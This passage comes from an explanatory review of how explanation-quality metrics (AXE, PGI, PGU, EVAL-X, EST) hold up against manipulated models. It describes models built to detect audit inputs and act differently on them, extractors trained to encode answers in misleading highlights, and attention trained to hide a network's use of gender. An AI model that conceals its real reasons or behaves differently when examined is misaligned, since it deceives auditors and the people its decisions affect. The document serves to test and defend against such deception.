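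A younger applicant with late payments has neighbours who also have late payments. The bank refused all the younger ones and half the older ones, or 75% overall, so a large enough vote will correctly predict her refusal. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so the correct explanations score close to 1. An explainer that swaps the two reasons scores 0.5, because a younger applicant's debt is unrelated to her result. A single neighbour model that used late payments for everyone would be right 75% of the time and couldn't distinguish the two explainers.

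In this example, the gap between the scores of correct and swapped explanations grows with k, the number of neighbours. The correct explanations score 0.75 with one neighbour, about 0.90 with five and about 0.95 with nine, while the swapped ones stay at 0.5. A small k also makes the scores noisier. If k is very large, though, the neighbours include people who don't resemble the applicant even on the named feature.

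In their example with four clusters, Rawal and colleagues found that AXE ranked the two explanations correctly for every k they tried, up to 10,000. With a larger k, the share of neighbours that agree with the model would gradually fall towards half, because only 10,000 of the 20,000 points lie on the same side as the point they were explaining.

Using separate models need not be slow, because the software can store each model and reuse it for any explanation with the same top n features. With 16 features, there are 1,820 possible sets of four, and a dataset of 1,000 rows needs models for at most 1,000 of them.

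### Why off-data behaviour doesn't affect the score

AXE's design almost guarantees that it passes test A, because it uses only the model's outputs for real applicants. An experiment is still needed to find out whether the correct explanation scores higher than the manipulated one.

Staying close to the data is harder for other methods, such as ManifoldShap, which has to identify unrealistic inputs in order to discard them. One approach Taufiq and colleagues suggest is to train a classifier to tell real records from altered ones, much like the detector inside the manipulated models. When that classifier mistakes an artificial record for a real one, the model's harmless rule can influence the explanation again. AXE doesn't need such a classifier because it creates no inputs.

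### The test on manipulated models

Rawal and colleagues used the same three datasets to compare AXE with PGI and PGU on the kind of model that Slack and colleagues designed, which uses a protected feature for real cases and a harmless foil feature for artificial ones. The German Credit models favoured men, and the COMPAS and Communities and Crime models favoured white people.

There were ten models. German Credit had two, one built to fool LIME and one built to fool SHAP, each with a single foil. The other two datasets had four each, because the researchers built two models against each explainer, one with a single foil and one with two.

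The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. One set named the protected feature as most important for every case, another named the foil, and a third named some other feature. In models with two foils, each foil had its own set. The researchers set n to 1 for all three metrics and averaged the scores in each set. A metric passed if the protected feature scored better than every foil.

Here are the scores for four of the ten models, each with one foil. The last two columns show whether the protected feature scored better than the foil and better than the average of the other features.

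| Model | Metric | Protected | Foil | Others | Beats foil? | Beats others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit, against LIME | AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 | Yes | Yes |
| | PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 | No | Yes |
| | PGU (lower is better) | 0.486 | 0.536 | 0.483 | Yes | No |
| COMPAS, against LIME | AXE | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 | Yes | Yes |
| | PGI | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 | Yes | No |
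| | PGU (lower is better) | 0.481 | 0.479 | 0.431 | No | No |
| COMPAS, against SHAP | AXE | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 | Yes | Yes |
| | PGI | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 | No | No |
| | PGU (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.090 | No | No |
| Communities and Crime, against SHAP | AXE | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.790 | Yes | Yes |
| | PGI | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| | PGU (lower is better) | 0.446 | 0.429 | 0.448 | No | Yes |

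Across all ten models, AXE scored the protected feature between 0.955 and 1.000 and the foils between 0.680 and 0.765. AXE passed all ten tests, PGI passed seven, and PGU passed three. Rawal and colleagues combine PGI and PGU into a 50% success rate for "sensitivity" metrics, which understates PGI's rate of 70% and overstates PGU's rate of 30%.

### A stricter pass mark

PGI passes the test on the COMPAS model built against LIME, but the features other than race and the foil average 0.067, about eleven times the score for race. An auditor who chose the explanation with the best PGI would avoid the foil but would probably still name a feature that played no part in any real decision.

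If the protected feature also has to beat the average of the other features, the results change as follows:

| Metric and rule | German Credit (2 tests) | COMPAS (4) | Communities and Crime (4) | Total passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AXE, either rule | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| PGI, must beat the foils | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| PGI, must beat the others too | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| PGU, must beat the foils | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
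| PGU, must beat the others too | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under the stricter rule, PGI also has a tie on the German Credit model built against SHAP, where sex and the other features each score 0.037.

Both of PGU's strict passes and one of its failures depend on tiny differences. In one pass, the protected feature scored 0.534 and the others scored 0.535. In the other pass, the gap was 0.003. In the failure, the scores were 0.481 and 0.479. The published table has no error bars, and a fresh draw of random noise might well change these results.

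AXE's margins are much larger. Its scores for the protected feature and the foil are all multiples of 0.01 in German Credit and 0.005 in Communities and Crime. This suggests that the researchers used 100 and 200 cases respectively, which would match the tenth of each dataset that Slack and colleagues held out for testing. AXE's narrowest win over a foil was 0.955 to 0.760 in Communities and Crime. With 200 cases, that means 191 correct guesses against 152, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

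Even the stricter rule doesn't show that the protected feature scored higher than every other feature. The other features' scores are averaged, which can hide one that scored almost as high as race. This is most likely in Communities and Crime, where the other features scored higher on AXE than the foil (0.790 against 0.765 for the model in the table). The foil was an invented column, while the real columns cover education, citizenship, police demographics and the like, some of which probably vary with a community's racial make-up.

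### Why PGI and PGU did badly

Rawal and colleagues think PGI and PGU fail because they are so similar to LIME and SHAP that a model built to fool the explainers also fools the metrics. The results support this explanation only weakly. PGI adds random noise to real cases, as LIME does, so it should be fooled by the models built against LIME. But PGI failed on one of the five models built against LIME and on two of the five built against SHAP.

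The dataset predicts PGI's results better. All four of its strict passes were in Communities and Crime, where the protected feature is the percentage of white residents and ranges from about 3% to nearly 100%. Noise can easily move a community near the cut-off across it. Sex in German Credit and race in COMPAS are yes-or-no columns, and a small amount of noise on a 0 or 1 may never be enough to change the decision. That would explain why noise on race changed the COMPAS models' output in only about 0.6% of trials, even though race decided nearly every real case.

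If so, PGI might have scored race just as badly on the original biased model. Rawal and colleagues report scores only for the altered models, so we can't separate the effect of the manipulation from that of the noise setting. The missing comparison matters much less for AXE, because the original and altered models give nearly the same outputs on real data.

PGU has a different weakness because it adds noise to every feature except the one the explanation names. With so many columns altered, the record will usually look artificial whichever feature stays fixed. The model then uses the harmless rule, whose answer will often differ from the biased rule's. On eight of the ten models, the output changed in 43% to 54% of trials for every set of explanations. Which feature the explanation named hardly affected the result, which would explain why PGU often ranked the explanations wrongly.

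### How much the ten passes show

The ten passes are closer to three independent results than to ten, because AXE uses only the models' outputs on real data, where all the models for a given dataset follow the same biased rule. Adding a second foil therefore changes almost nothing for AXE. For example, race scored 0.992 for one of the two COMPAS models built against LIME and 0.990 for the other.

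The high scores for the protected feature remove one worry about the test, that the foil explanations might often have been correct. Some of the original models from Slack and colleagues departed from the biased rule on a quarter of real communities, where the foil explanation was correct. Race could hardly have recovered 95.5% or 98.5% of the outputs if Rawal's versions had departed from the rule that often. They must have followed it more closely, so their foil explanations were false in nearly every case.

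The published foil scores for COMPAS, between 0.73 and 0.76, are harder to explain. About 51% of the defendants are African American, and the foil is supposed to be unrelated to race, so a guess based on the foil should be right about half the time, as guesses based on the other features were (0.53).

One possible cause is that the software counted each case among its own neighbours, which the published algorithm doesn't rule out. The case's own vote is always correct, so with k = 3, a completely uninformative feature could score 0.75. But this should also have raised the other features' scores, so it isn't a satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, the foil scored higher than it should have, which doesn't cast doubt on AXE's ranking of race above it but does make the size of the gap unreliable.

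The foil's scores of 0.68 and 0.69 in German Credit are unsurprising. Men make up 69% of the applicants, so someone who always guessed the more common decision would be right about 69% of the time.

The handwritten explanations also don't test whether AXE works when different people need different explanations. Each of the main sets gave the same feature for every case, so a single neighbour model for the whole dataset would have produced the same scores.

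### Models that combine features

AXE does well on these models because the protected feature alone is enough to recover almost every output. Many real models combine features, and for those models the correct explanation may not score well with n = 1.

Suppose a model says yes when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, is present. Both are present half the time and are unrelated, and the model ignores a third feature, X₃. Knowing X₁ alone tells us nothing about the output, because the answer depends entirely on X₂. The scores with plenty of data would be:

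| Ranking in the explanation | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

With n = 1, naming X₁ scores no better than naming the feature the model ignores. Combining all values of n helps, because the ranking that puts both relevant features first then scores best. The last two rankings still tie, even though only one of them starts with a feature the model uses.

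Slack and colleagues used this same rule to combine the foils in their two-foil models. But the rule applied only to artificial inputs, so AXE was never tested against it.

AXE also checks only whether the named features were enough to produce the output, not whether the output depended on them. It isn't among the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues rewrite in a common form, but it fits that form easily. It compares an applicant with real people who have similar values for the named features, and counts in the explanation's favour whenever the model gave them the same output. AXE is therefore similar to sufficiency, except that it uses real people's values for the unnamed features instead of deleting them.

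In the earlier example, a bank refuses anyone with late payments or heavy debt. For an applicant with both, an explanation that names late payments gets a perfect score, because the bank refused everyone else with late payments. An explanation that names debt scores equally well. For an accepted applicant with neither problem, an explanation that names late payments scores much lower, because some of the other people without late payments were refused for heavy debt.

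This may be acceptable for a notice of refusal, since each reason was enough to justify the decision. But an applicant may want to know which single change would reverse the decision, and AXE doesn't measure whether an explanation identifies it.

### Close substitutes for the protected feature

In the published tests, the foils and the average of the other features all scored below 0.8. A lender looking for a believable false explanation could choose a column that matches the protected feature much more closely, and AXE would then have to rely almost entirely on the few people for whom the two columns differ. If the columns match for 95% of people, an auditor needs 59 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one person for whom they differ. If they match for 99% of people, the auditor needs 299 records, and if they match for 99.9%, almost 3,000. A single such person would be weak evidence,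 because the detector inside a manipulated model sometimes makes mistakes.

There is some evidence that redundant columns cause this kind of trouble in real data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a gradient-based explainer for tabular data, compares five explainers by removing the features each one ranks highest and retraining the model. The explainers scored between 0.3940 and 0.4005 on the Adult census data and between 0.3743 and 0.3834 on a credit dataset. Scores varied by up to 0.004 between repeated runs, so the differences between explainers were barely larger than the noise.

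The paper concludes that all five explainers identify features of similar importance. It also notes that the retrained models may have switched to correlated columns after losing the important ones. In that case the test would produce similar scores even if some explainers were better than others. AXE doesn't retrain the model, but it also relies on how well a set of columns predicts an output, so correlated columns should make its scores similar too.

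When two columns match perfectly, AXE can't pass test B, which can hurt an honest lender as well as help a dishonest one. If the bank uses only the postal district, AXE still gives a perfect score to an explanation that attributes its decisions to ethnicity. Rawal and colleagues' 2026 claim that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions" is too strong. A high score shows that the protected feature is enough to predict the model's decisions, which is also true when the model relies on a close substitute.

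### The comparison on OpenXAI

Rawal and colleagues also ran AXE on unmanipulated models from OpenXAI, the public benchmark from Agarwal and colleagues. This comparison used a logistic regression and a neural network for each of four datasets: German Credit, COMPAS, Adult, and a set of home equity credit applications.

The attributions came from LIME, SHAP, four gradient-based methods and a baseline that assigned importance at random. The researchers scored them with AXE at four values of k (1, 3, 5 and 9) and with eight older metrics. The older metrics were PGI, PGU, the four agreement metrics from the bank example and two that compare the order of the features with a reference. The last six need a reference, so the researchers could use them only on the logistic regressions.

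AXE gave broadly similar results for all four values of k, whereas PGI depends heavily on the amount of noise. This consistency makes it less likely that the software always counts a case as its own neighbour, because most explanations would then have scored close to 1 at k = 1. The agreement metrics often contradicted one another, even though they all used the same reference.

The random explainer is the best check in this comparison because it is the only one of the seven that is certain to be bad. PGI and PGU ranked it surprisingly high. Rawal and colleagues say that none of the older metrics reliably separated it from the real explainers. They attribute PGI's result to its sensitivity to the amount of noise. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the noise in this experiment to check.

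For the six real explainers, the comparison can't show which metric is right, because nobody knows the correct explanation of the neural networks' decisions. Agreement between four versions of AXE shows only that the choice of k matters little. The researchers standardised each metric's scores before plotting them, so that every metric had the same average and spread across the explainers. This makes metrics with different scales comparable, but can make a difference of 0.001 look as large as one of 0.1. Averaging over n adds to this problem, because every explanation gets the same score once all the features are included.

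No one seems to have independently replicated these results yet. The same team wrote the 2026 paper and reprinted the ten sets of scores from 2025 instead of running the test again. Rawal and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could find out fairly easily where the high foil scores in COMPAS came from.

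## Can an explanation score well by encoding the answer?

AXE gives an explanation a higher score when it helps to recover the model's output, but an explanation can do this without showing what caused the output. Hsia and colleagues describe such answer-encoding explanations with the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. As its explanation, the program highlights one character in each review, a full stop if the label is positive and a comma if it is negative. Anyone who knows this code can recover every label from the highlights without learning why the program chose it.

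The risk that an explanation encodes the answer is greatest in programs with two parts, an extractor and a classifier. The extractor reads the whole review and selects a few words, which the classifier uses to predict the label. Developers usually train the two parts together, so the extractor can learn to predict the label itself and signal it through its choice of words. The design still looks trustworthy because the classifier sees only the selected words.

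The classifier then does depend on the full stop. Deleting it removes the information the classifier needs to predict the label, and the prediction stays the same when everything else is deleted. But the explanation leaves out the parts of the review that the extractor used.

### Codes that EVAL-X can read

Jethani and colleagues (2021) designed EVAL-X to catch these codes. An auditor trains a separate evaluator model to predict the true labels of reviews with random words hidden, then gives it only the highlighted words. The evaluator has never learned the code, and full stops are about as common in bad reviews as in good ones, so it should do little better than guessing when given only a full stop. Hsia and colleagues count a method as caught if the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10% below the original model's.

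EVAL-X would probably detect the punctuation code, which Hsia and colleagues didn't test. They tested two codes made of words that the evaluator can already use to make predictions.

One code uses word counts. It measures how much more often each word appears in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other. Once the model has labelled a review, the code highlights the words in that review that most favour the chosen label. It uses no other information about the model. On the Movies dataset, where the model was 92.5% accurate, the evaluator did as follows:

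| Words highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The code goes undetected with ten words or more. This probably works even for many reviews that the model labels wrongly, since a negative review often contains some praise that the code can highlight.

The other code searches each review for a word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. With direct access to the evaluator, one word per review is enough, if the review contains such a word. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without direct access, by training four imitations of the evaluator and combining their votes. The real evaluator's accuracy was 83.0% with 50 words and 91.0% with 100, which was again high enough to escape detection.

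The word-count highlights are meaningful, because "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. According to Hsia and colleagues, EVAL-X is more about justifying the label than explaining the model, and "superb" justifies the label reasonably well. But if the model had based its prediction on the reviewer's name, the code would have highlighted the same words and received the same score. EVAL-X therefore can't pass test B.

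### Why training can favour a code

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, proved that some training methods make a code as good as any other solution. They studied graph neural networks, which classify objects made of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules made of atoms joined by bonds. A self-explainable graph network has an extractor e that selects part of the graph G and a classifier g that sees only this part:

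f(G) = g(e(G))

Their main example is an artificial dataset called RBGV, after its red, blue, green and violet nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which aren't connected to anything and have no bearing on the label. The following network is always right:

- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It highlights the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise.
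- The classifier outputs "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

The explanation never mentions red or blue, although the extractor's count of them decides every case.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose every graph in the data contains the same marker nodes, one for each label, and has a single correct label. Suppose also that the extractor must highlight at least one node, and that it highlights each node either fully or not at all. Then a network that highlights the marker for the correct label achieves the lowest possible expected loss under the training objectives of five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN).

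Most of these objectives penalize each highlighted node because developers want short explanations. SMGNN's objective adds λ times the share of nodes highlighted to the classification error. Consider a graph with 30 blue nodes, 18 red, one green and one violet, and let λ be 0.4, as in one of the experiments. A code that highlights a single node has a penalty of 0.4/50, or 0.008. An honest explanation has to include 19 blue nodes to guarantee a blue majority whatever happens to the other nodes, so its penalty is 0.152. The code predicts the label equally well, so its smaller penalty gives it a better score. CAL's objective has no size penalty, so there the code only ties with an honest explanation.

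The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a code. In RBGV, highlighting one blue node for "positive" and one red node for "negative" gives an equally low loss. Swapping the green and violet markers also leaves the loss unchanged, so two equally good networks can use the same explanation for opposite labels.

The markers don't have to be single nodes or appear in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to small patterns of nodes, provided that each pattern can be assigned to one label so that every graph contains at least one pattern assigned to its own label. If these patterns are no larger than the true explanation, using them incurs no greater penalty than using the true explanation, even when they are uninformative about the label.

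### Training networks to show a chosen explanation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained networks to use codes of this kind. They chose a false explanation for each label and added a penalty that pushed the scores of the chosen nodes towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. They used four datasets:

- RBGV, where the chosen explanations were the green and violet nodes
- MNISTsp, which turns images of handwritten digits into graphs, where they were background patches
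- MUTAG, which contains 4,337 molecules, where they were hydrogen atoms for one label and carbon atoms for the other
- SST2P, which contains short texts with positive or negative sentiment, where they were a comma for negative and a full stop for positive

The researchers had added one comma and one full stop to every text in SST2P, so this is the punctuation code from the film-review example.

The table gives test accuracy after ordinary training and after training with the false explanations. DIR is another design, not covered by the theorem, that always highlights a fixed share of the nodes.

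| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBGV | 100.0% → 99.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| MNISTsp | 94.7% → 93.8% | 41.8% → 94.7% | 89.9% → 95.3% |
| MUTAG | 80.6% → 79.6% | 76.1% → 77.5% | 79.2% → 78.2% |
| SST2P | 84.0% → 82.6% | 84.3% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 82.8% |

In most settings, accuracy changed by two percentage points or less. On the digit graphs, two of the networks improved, and DIR's accuracy more than doubled. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that learning to encode the label can make training easier.

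The networks' explanations also matched the chosen ones closely, with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, which scored 59% on test texts much shorter than the training texts, but 96.5% on texts more like the training data.

The networks in each pair have similar accuracy, but Azzolin and colleagues don't report how many individual predictions changed, so the two may not make the same predictions. This matters little for judging the explanations, because a comma that appears in every text can't by itself indicate which texts are negative. An accurate network that highlights only the comma must therefore be using other information.

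Another experiment comes closer to fairwashing, because its false explanations look reasonable. The researchers coloured two corners of each digit image so that the colour revealed the digit, and treated the colour as a protected feature. They then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings. Both networks were at least 99.9% accurate on validation data. When the researchers replaced the colours with those of other digits, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Both networks therefore relied heavily on the colours, which their explanations left out.

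### Looking between the explanation and the whole graph

The trained networks produce many explanations known to be false, so Azzolin and colleagues used these explanations to test quality metrics. Most were perturbation metrics that alter the graph and rerun the whole network, including the extractor.

Consider an RBGV graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The network counts the colours, predicts "negative" and highlights the green node. Here is how several tests would treat that explanation:

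| Test | What the network receives | New output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete everything else | The green node alone | Negative, because 0 red and 0 blue is a tie | Accept |
| Delete edges elsewhere | All the nodes, with fewer edges | Negative | Accept |
| Swap everything else | The green node and the rest of another negative graph | Negative | Accept |
| Delete the explanation | Everything except the green node | Undecided | Accept |
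| Keep the explanation and any part of the rest | The green and violet nodes and two blue nodes | Positive | Reject |

Deleting the explanation tests whether the classifier depends on it. This test can't expose an encoded answer, because the classifier always depends on the code, which here is the green node. Requiring an explanation to also pass the test in the first row doesn't help, since the green node passes both.

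The last row is an example of the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose. For an explanation R of a graph G, it is

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), taken over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where d measures the distance between two outputs. In words, EST keeps the explanation, tries every combination of the remaining nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the output. Lower is better. If the explanation contains everything that matters, none of these combinations should change the output.

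Testing all the larger subgraphs helps because an explanation that encodes the answer can give the same output as the full graph. The green node alone does this, but some subgraphs between the two don't. EST can also remove nodes and edges together, so it works whether the network relies on nodes or edges.

Trying every combination is impossible for large graphs. If 50 nodes lie outside the explanation, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose which to keep, even before considering edges. Azzolin and colleagues therefore drew 50 random subgraphs for each explanation, keeping each node outside it with probability one half and then doing the same for the edges. They also limited the other metrics to 50 alterations.

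### How many false explanations each metric rejected

A sufficiency metric rejected an explanation if any of the metric's alterations changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain. A necessity metric rejected an explanation if any alteration left the prediction unchanged. The table gives the percentage of false explanations each metric rejected (higher is better), as a range over the three network designs.

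| Metric | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete everything else | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete edges elsewhere | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap everything else | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Disturb the relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Two other metrics delete edges inside the explanation. They rejected between 44% and 75% on MNISTsp and MUTAG, but didn't apply to the other two datasets because the chosen nodes there had no edges.

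How well a metric detects false explanations can depend heavily on the dataset. Deleting edges detects 99% of them on MNISTsp but almost none on RBGV, where the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. An auditor who had tested this metric only on MNISTsp would greatly overestimate its reliability.

A high rejection rate can also mean that a metric rejects nearly everything. To check this, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks on RBGV and MNISTsp to highlight everything they needed, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. EST rejected between 1% and 7% of these correct explanations. The metric that swaps everything outside the explanation rejected between 35% and 93% of them, so its 99% rejection rate for manipulated explanations on MNISTsp is much weaker evidence than it appears that it can tell the two apart.

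An example shows why swapping fails here. One positive graph has 10 blue nodes and 5 red ones, another has 60 blue and 40 red, and each explanation highlights all the blue nodes in its graph. Combining the first explanation with the rest of the second graph gives 10 blue nodes and 40 red ones, which is negative. The metric therefore rejects the first explanation, even though it was sufficient for its original graph.

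EST's results on RBGV are disappointing, probably because it draws at random, whereas a complete search would reject nearly every false explanation there. Suppose a network counts perfectly and a graph has 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones. If each node is kept with probability one half, blue outnumbers red in about 1.8% of draws, so 50 draws would expose the code about 59% of the time. With 80 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the chance per draw is less than one in a billion, but deleting only red nodes would easily expose the code.

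More draws help a little. For GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65% as the researchers increased the number of draws, while the other metrics barely improved or levelled off at around 17%. Searching for damaging deletions might work much better than drawing deletions at random.

EST also missed about half of the plausible digit explanations that hid the use of colour, rejecting 54% of GSAT's and 51% of SMGNN's. Deleting everything outside the explanation worked about as well, with rejection rates of 45% and 51%. Deleting edges worked much worse, with rates of 16% and 0%.

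### True explanations that fail and useless ones that pass

EST can reject a true explanation because it runs the network on partial graphs. Half a molecule may not resemble anything in the training data, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some true explanations than let false ones deceive users.

A model like m′ from test A could exploit this. If an auditor kept a refused woman's sex fixed and blanked out her other details, m′ might accept her, and a test like EST would then reject the true explanation. Azzolin and colleagues trained their networks to show false explanations, but not to recognise and respond differently to the partial graphs that EST creates.

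EST does not catch the opposite problem, redundancy. An explanation that contains everything relevant passes no matter what else it contains, so a lender could hide the applicant's sex in a list of every column on the form and get a perfect score. Limiting the size of the explanation would prevent this, but it would also make codes more attractive.

### Codes that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks normally, without choosing their explanations, but with settings that encouraged short ones. Some of these networks still produced explanations that encoded the answer. The table shows what the networks highlighted in a representative run, and their average accuracy and rejection rates over several runs.

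| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Highlighted | EST | Delete everything else | Delete edges elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIR, RBGV | 98.0% | The violet node for negative, roughly one blue node for positive | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| SMGNN, MNISTsp | 86.8% | Background patches | 99.5% | 69% | 96% |
| DIR, SST2P | 82.5% | Commas and full stops for negative, often words like "the" for positive | 50% | 38% | 14% |
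| GSAT, MNISTsp | 94.7% | The digit and some background | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| SMGNN, SST2P | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| GSAT, SST2P | 84.0% | Every word | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DIR's explanations on SST2P are close to the punctuation code, though this time nobody had set out to produce it. But the researchers made a code more likely by cutting the share of nodes that DIR could highlight from 60% to 10% on SST2P and from 50% to 1% on RBGV. An explanation with room for only one or two nodes could not show that the network was counting up to 100 of them. These results show that codes can arise by accident when explanations have to be very short, but not how common they are in networks that people use.

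Whether some of these explanations are codes is also a matter of judgement. GSAT on RBGV usually highlighted a single red node for "negative" and a single blue node for "positive". These colours do matter, so a reader would learn something true, but the explanation doesn't show that the network compares totals. In one run, EST rejected 59% of these explanations, while a test that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected 1%.

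Azzolin and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent codes, none of them reliable. One is to train an opposing model to predict the label from whatever the extractor leaves out, so that the extractor has to include all the useful information. DIR uses a similar method and still produced codes. Another is to make the extractor and the classifier share internal layers, as GSAT does, but GSAT still highlighted a single node for a counting task. A later extension of EVAL-X adds a model to estimate how much the choice of highlighted words reveals about the label. It relies on training with random deletions, which doesn't suit tasks like RBGV, where deleting nodes at random can change the correct answer.

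### Choosing a convenient feature for each case

AXE has a similar weakness. Rawal and colleagues let each case have its own explanation, because different people may have been refused for different reasons. But this also lets an explainer pick whichever feature happens to give the right answer for each case. Rawal and colleagues don't examine this possibility in either of their papers, so the figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

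Suppose a bank refuses half its applicants, all of them women, and accepts the other half, all of them men. The data also contain five columns of random numbers that are unrelated to sex or to one another. With n = 1, an explanation that names a random column gets the right vote from the nearest neighbours half the time. Now let an explainer look up the votes for all five columns and name one that gives the right answer for the applicant at hand. It fails only if all five votes are wrong:

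1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.969

All these explanations are false, because the bank considered only sex. In Rawal and colleagues' tests, the correct explanations scored lower than this on three of the ten manipulated models. With ten random columns, the false explanations would score 0.999.

The calculation assumes that:

- the two decisions are equally common;
- the five votes are independent of one another, which is roughly true if the dataset is large and each column has many different values;
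- the number of neighbours k is odd, so there are no ties;
- the explainer knows the bank's decisions and the rows that AXE will use; and
- an applicant does not count as her own neighbour.

The last assumption may not hold, because the algorithm that Rawal and colleagues published doesn't rule out counting an applicant as her own neighbour. The weakness is still present if she is counted. With k = 3, a random column would then score 0.75 instead of 0.5, and choosing among five columns would score 1 − (1/4)⁵, or 0.999.

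In this example, the correct explanation still scores highest, because naming sex scores 1. But a correct explanation can be outscored when the model combines features. For the bank that judges younger applicants by late payments and older ones by debt, the correct explanations score only about 0.90 with five neighbours. If that bank's data also had five random columns, an explainer that chose among them would score 0.97.

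The tests on manipulated models couldn't reveal this problem because each main set of explanations named the same feature for everyone. An explainer that always names the same random column scores only 0.5.

Averaging over n makes it harder to score well by encoding the answer. After choosing the first column, the explainer has only four left for second place, three for third, and so on. Choosing the best available column at each step would score about 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.50 for n from 1 to 5, an average of 0.81. A search over all 120 orders could do better, but an honest ranking with sex first should usually score close to 1 in a large dataset.

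A better defence is to score the explanations on rows that the explainer had no access to. The columns are random, so their votes in one sample don't predict their votes in another, and the false explanations' scores fall back to 0.5.

Even with fresh data, a lender could use weak clues instead of random numbers, much as the word-count code did with EVAL-X. Suppose that late payments, heavy debt, short credit history, low savings and frequent moves each match the bank's decision 70% of the time and are otherwise unrelated to one another. The bank still decides only by sex. For each refused woman, the explainer names one of these problems that she has, and for each accepted man it names one that he doesn't have. With many neighbours, the vote will nearly always be right when the named clue fits the decision. At least one of the five clues fits in 99.8% of cases (1 − 0.3⁵), and this pattern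 would hold in a new sample too.

Most of the refused women would then receive a reason that is true of them and counts against borrowers in general, but played no part in the decision. An auditor could expose this by changing the applicant's sex while keeping the named problem fixed, as long as the bank's model doesn't treat altered records differently from real ones.

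## Can metrics tell apart language models that give the same answer for different reasons?

Many language models use attention, which gives each word in a text a weight when combining them, and researchers often read those weights as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different weights could give the same output. For one bad film review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" left the model's score at 0.01. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them one text at a time with the rest of the network fixed. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to produce such weights, the results were less extreme, and on three of four datasets they were much less useful than the original weights for guiding a simpler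 model. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians while paying almost no attention to gendered words like "Ms." In one network, attention to those words fell from 50% to under 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Three people thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the altered ones.

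Pruthi and colleagues had good evidence that gender still mattered, because a network trained without the gender words was only 93.3% accurate. A language model that explains its answers in ordinary sentences is harder to check, because deleting a word from the question doesn't show whether the stated reason is true. A controlled test needs a model whose real reason for its answers is known in advance.

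### Editing a model to fix its reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create the pairs of models that Test B needs, which give the same answer for different reasons, by editing facts stored in a language model. For example, they edit one copy of the model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Both copies should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is correct only for the first.

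They score a metric F by its diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which it prefers the true explanation:

D(F) = (1/N) Σ 1[ F(e_true, M) > F(e_false, M) ]

Here M is the edited model, N is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. They treat 0.5 as chance level. Earlier studies of text classifiers used random explanations as the false ones, but for prose explanations, random text would be obviously bad.

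There were four tasks:

- Fact-checking used questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asked, for example, which country is to Paris as Greece is to Athens. A model can answer France because Paris is its capital or merely because Paris is a city there, and the edits changed some countries' capitals.
- Object counting asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture.
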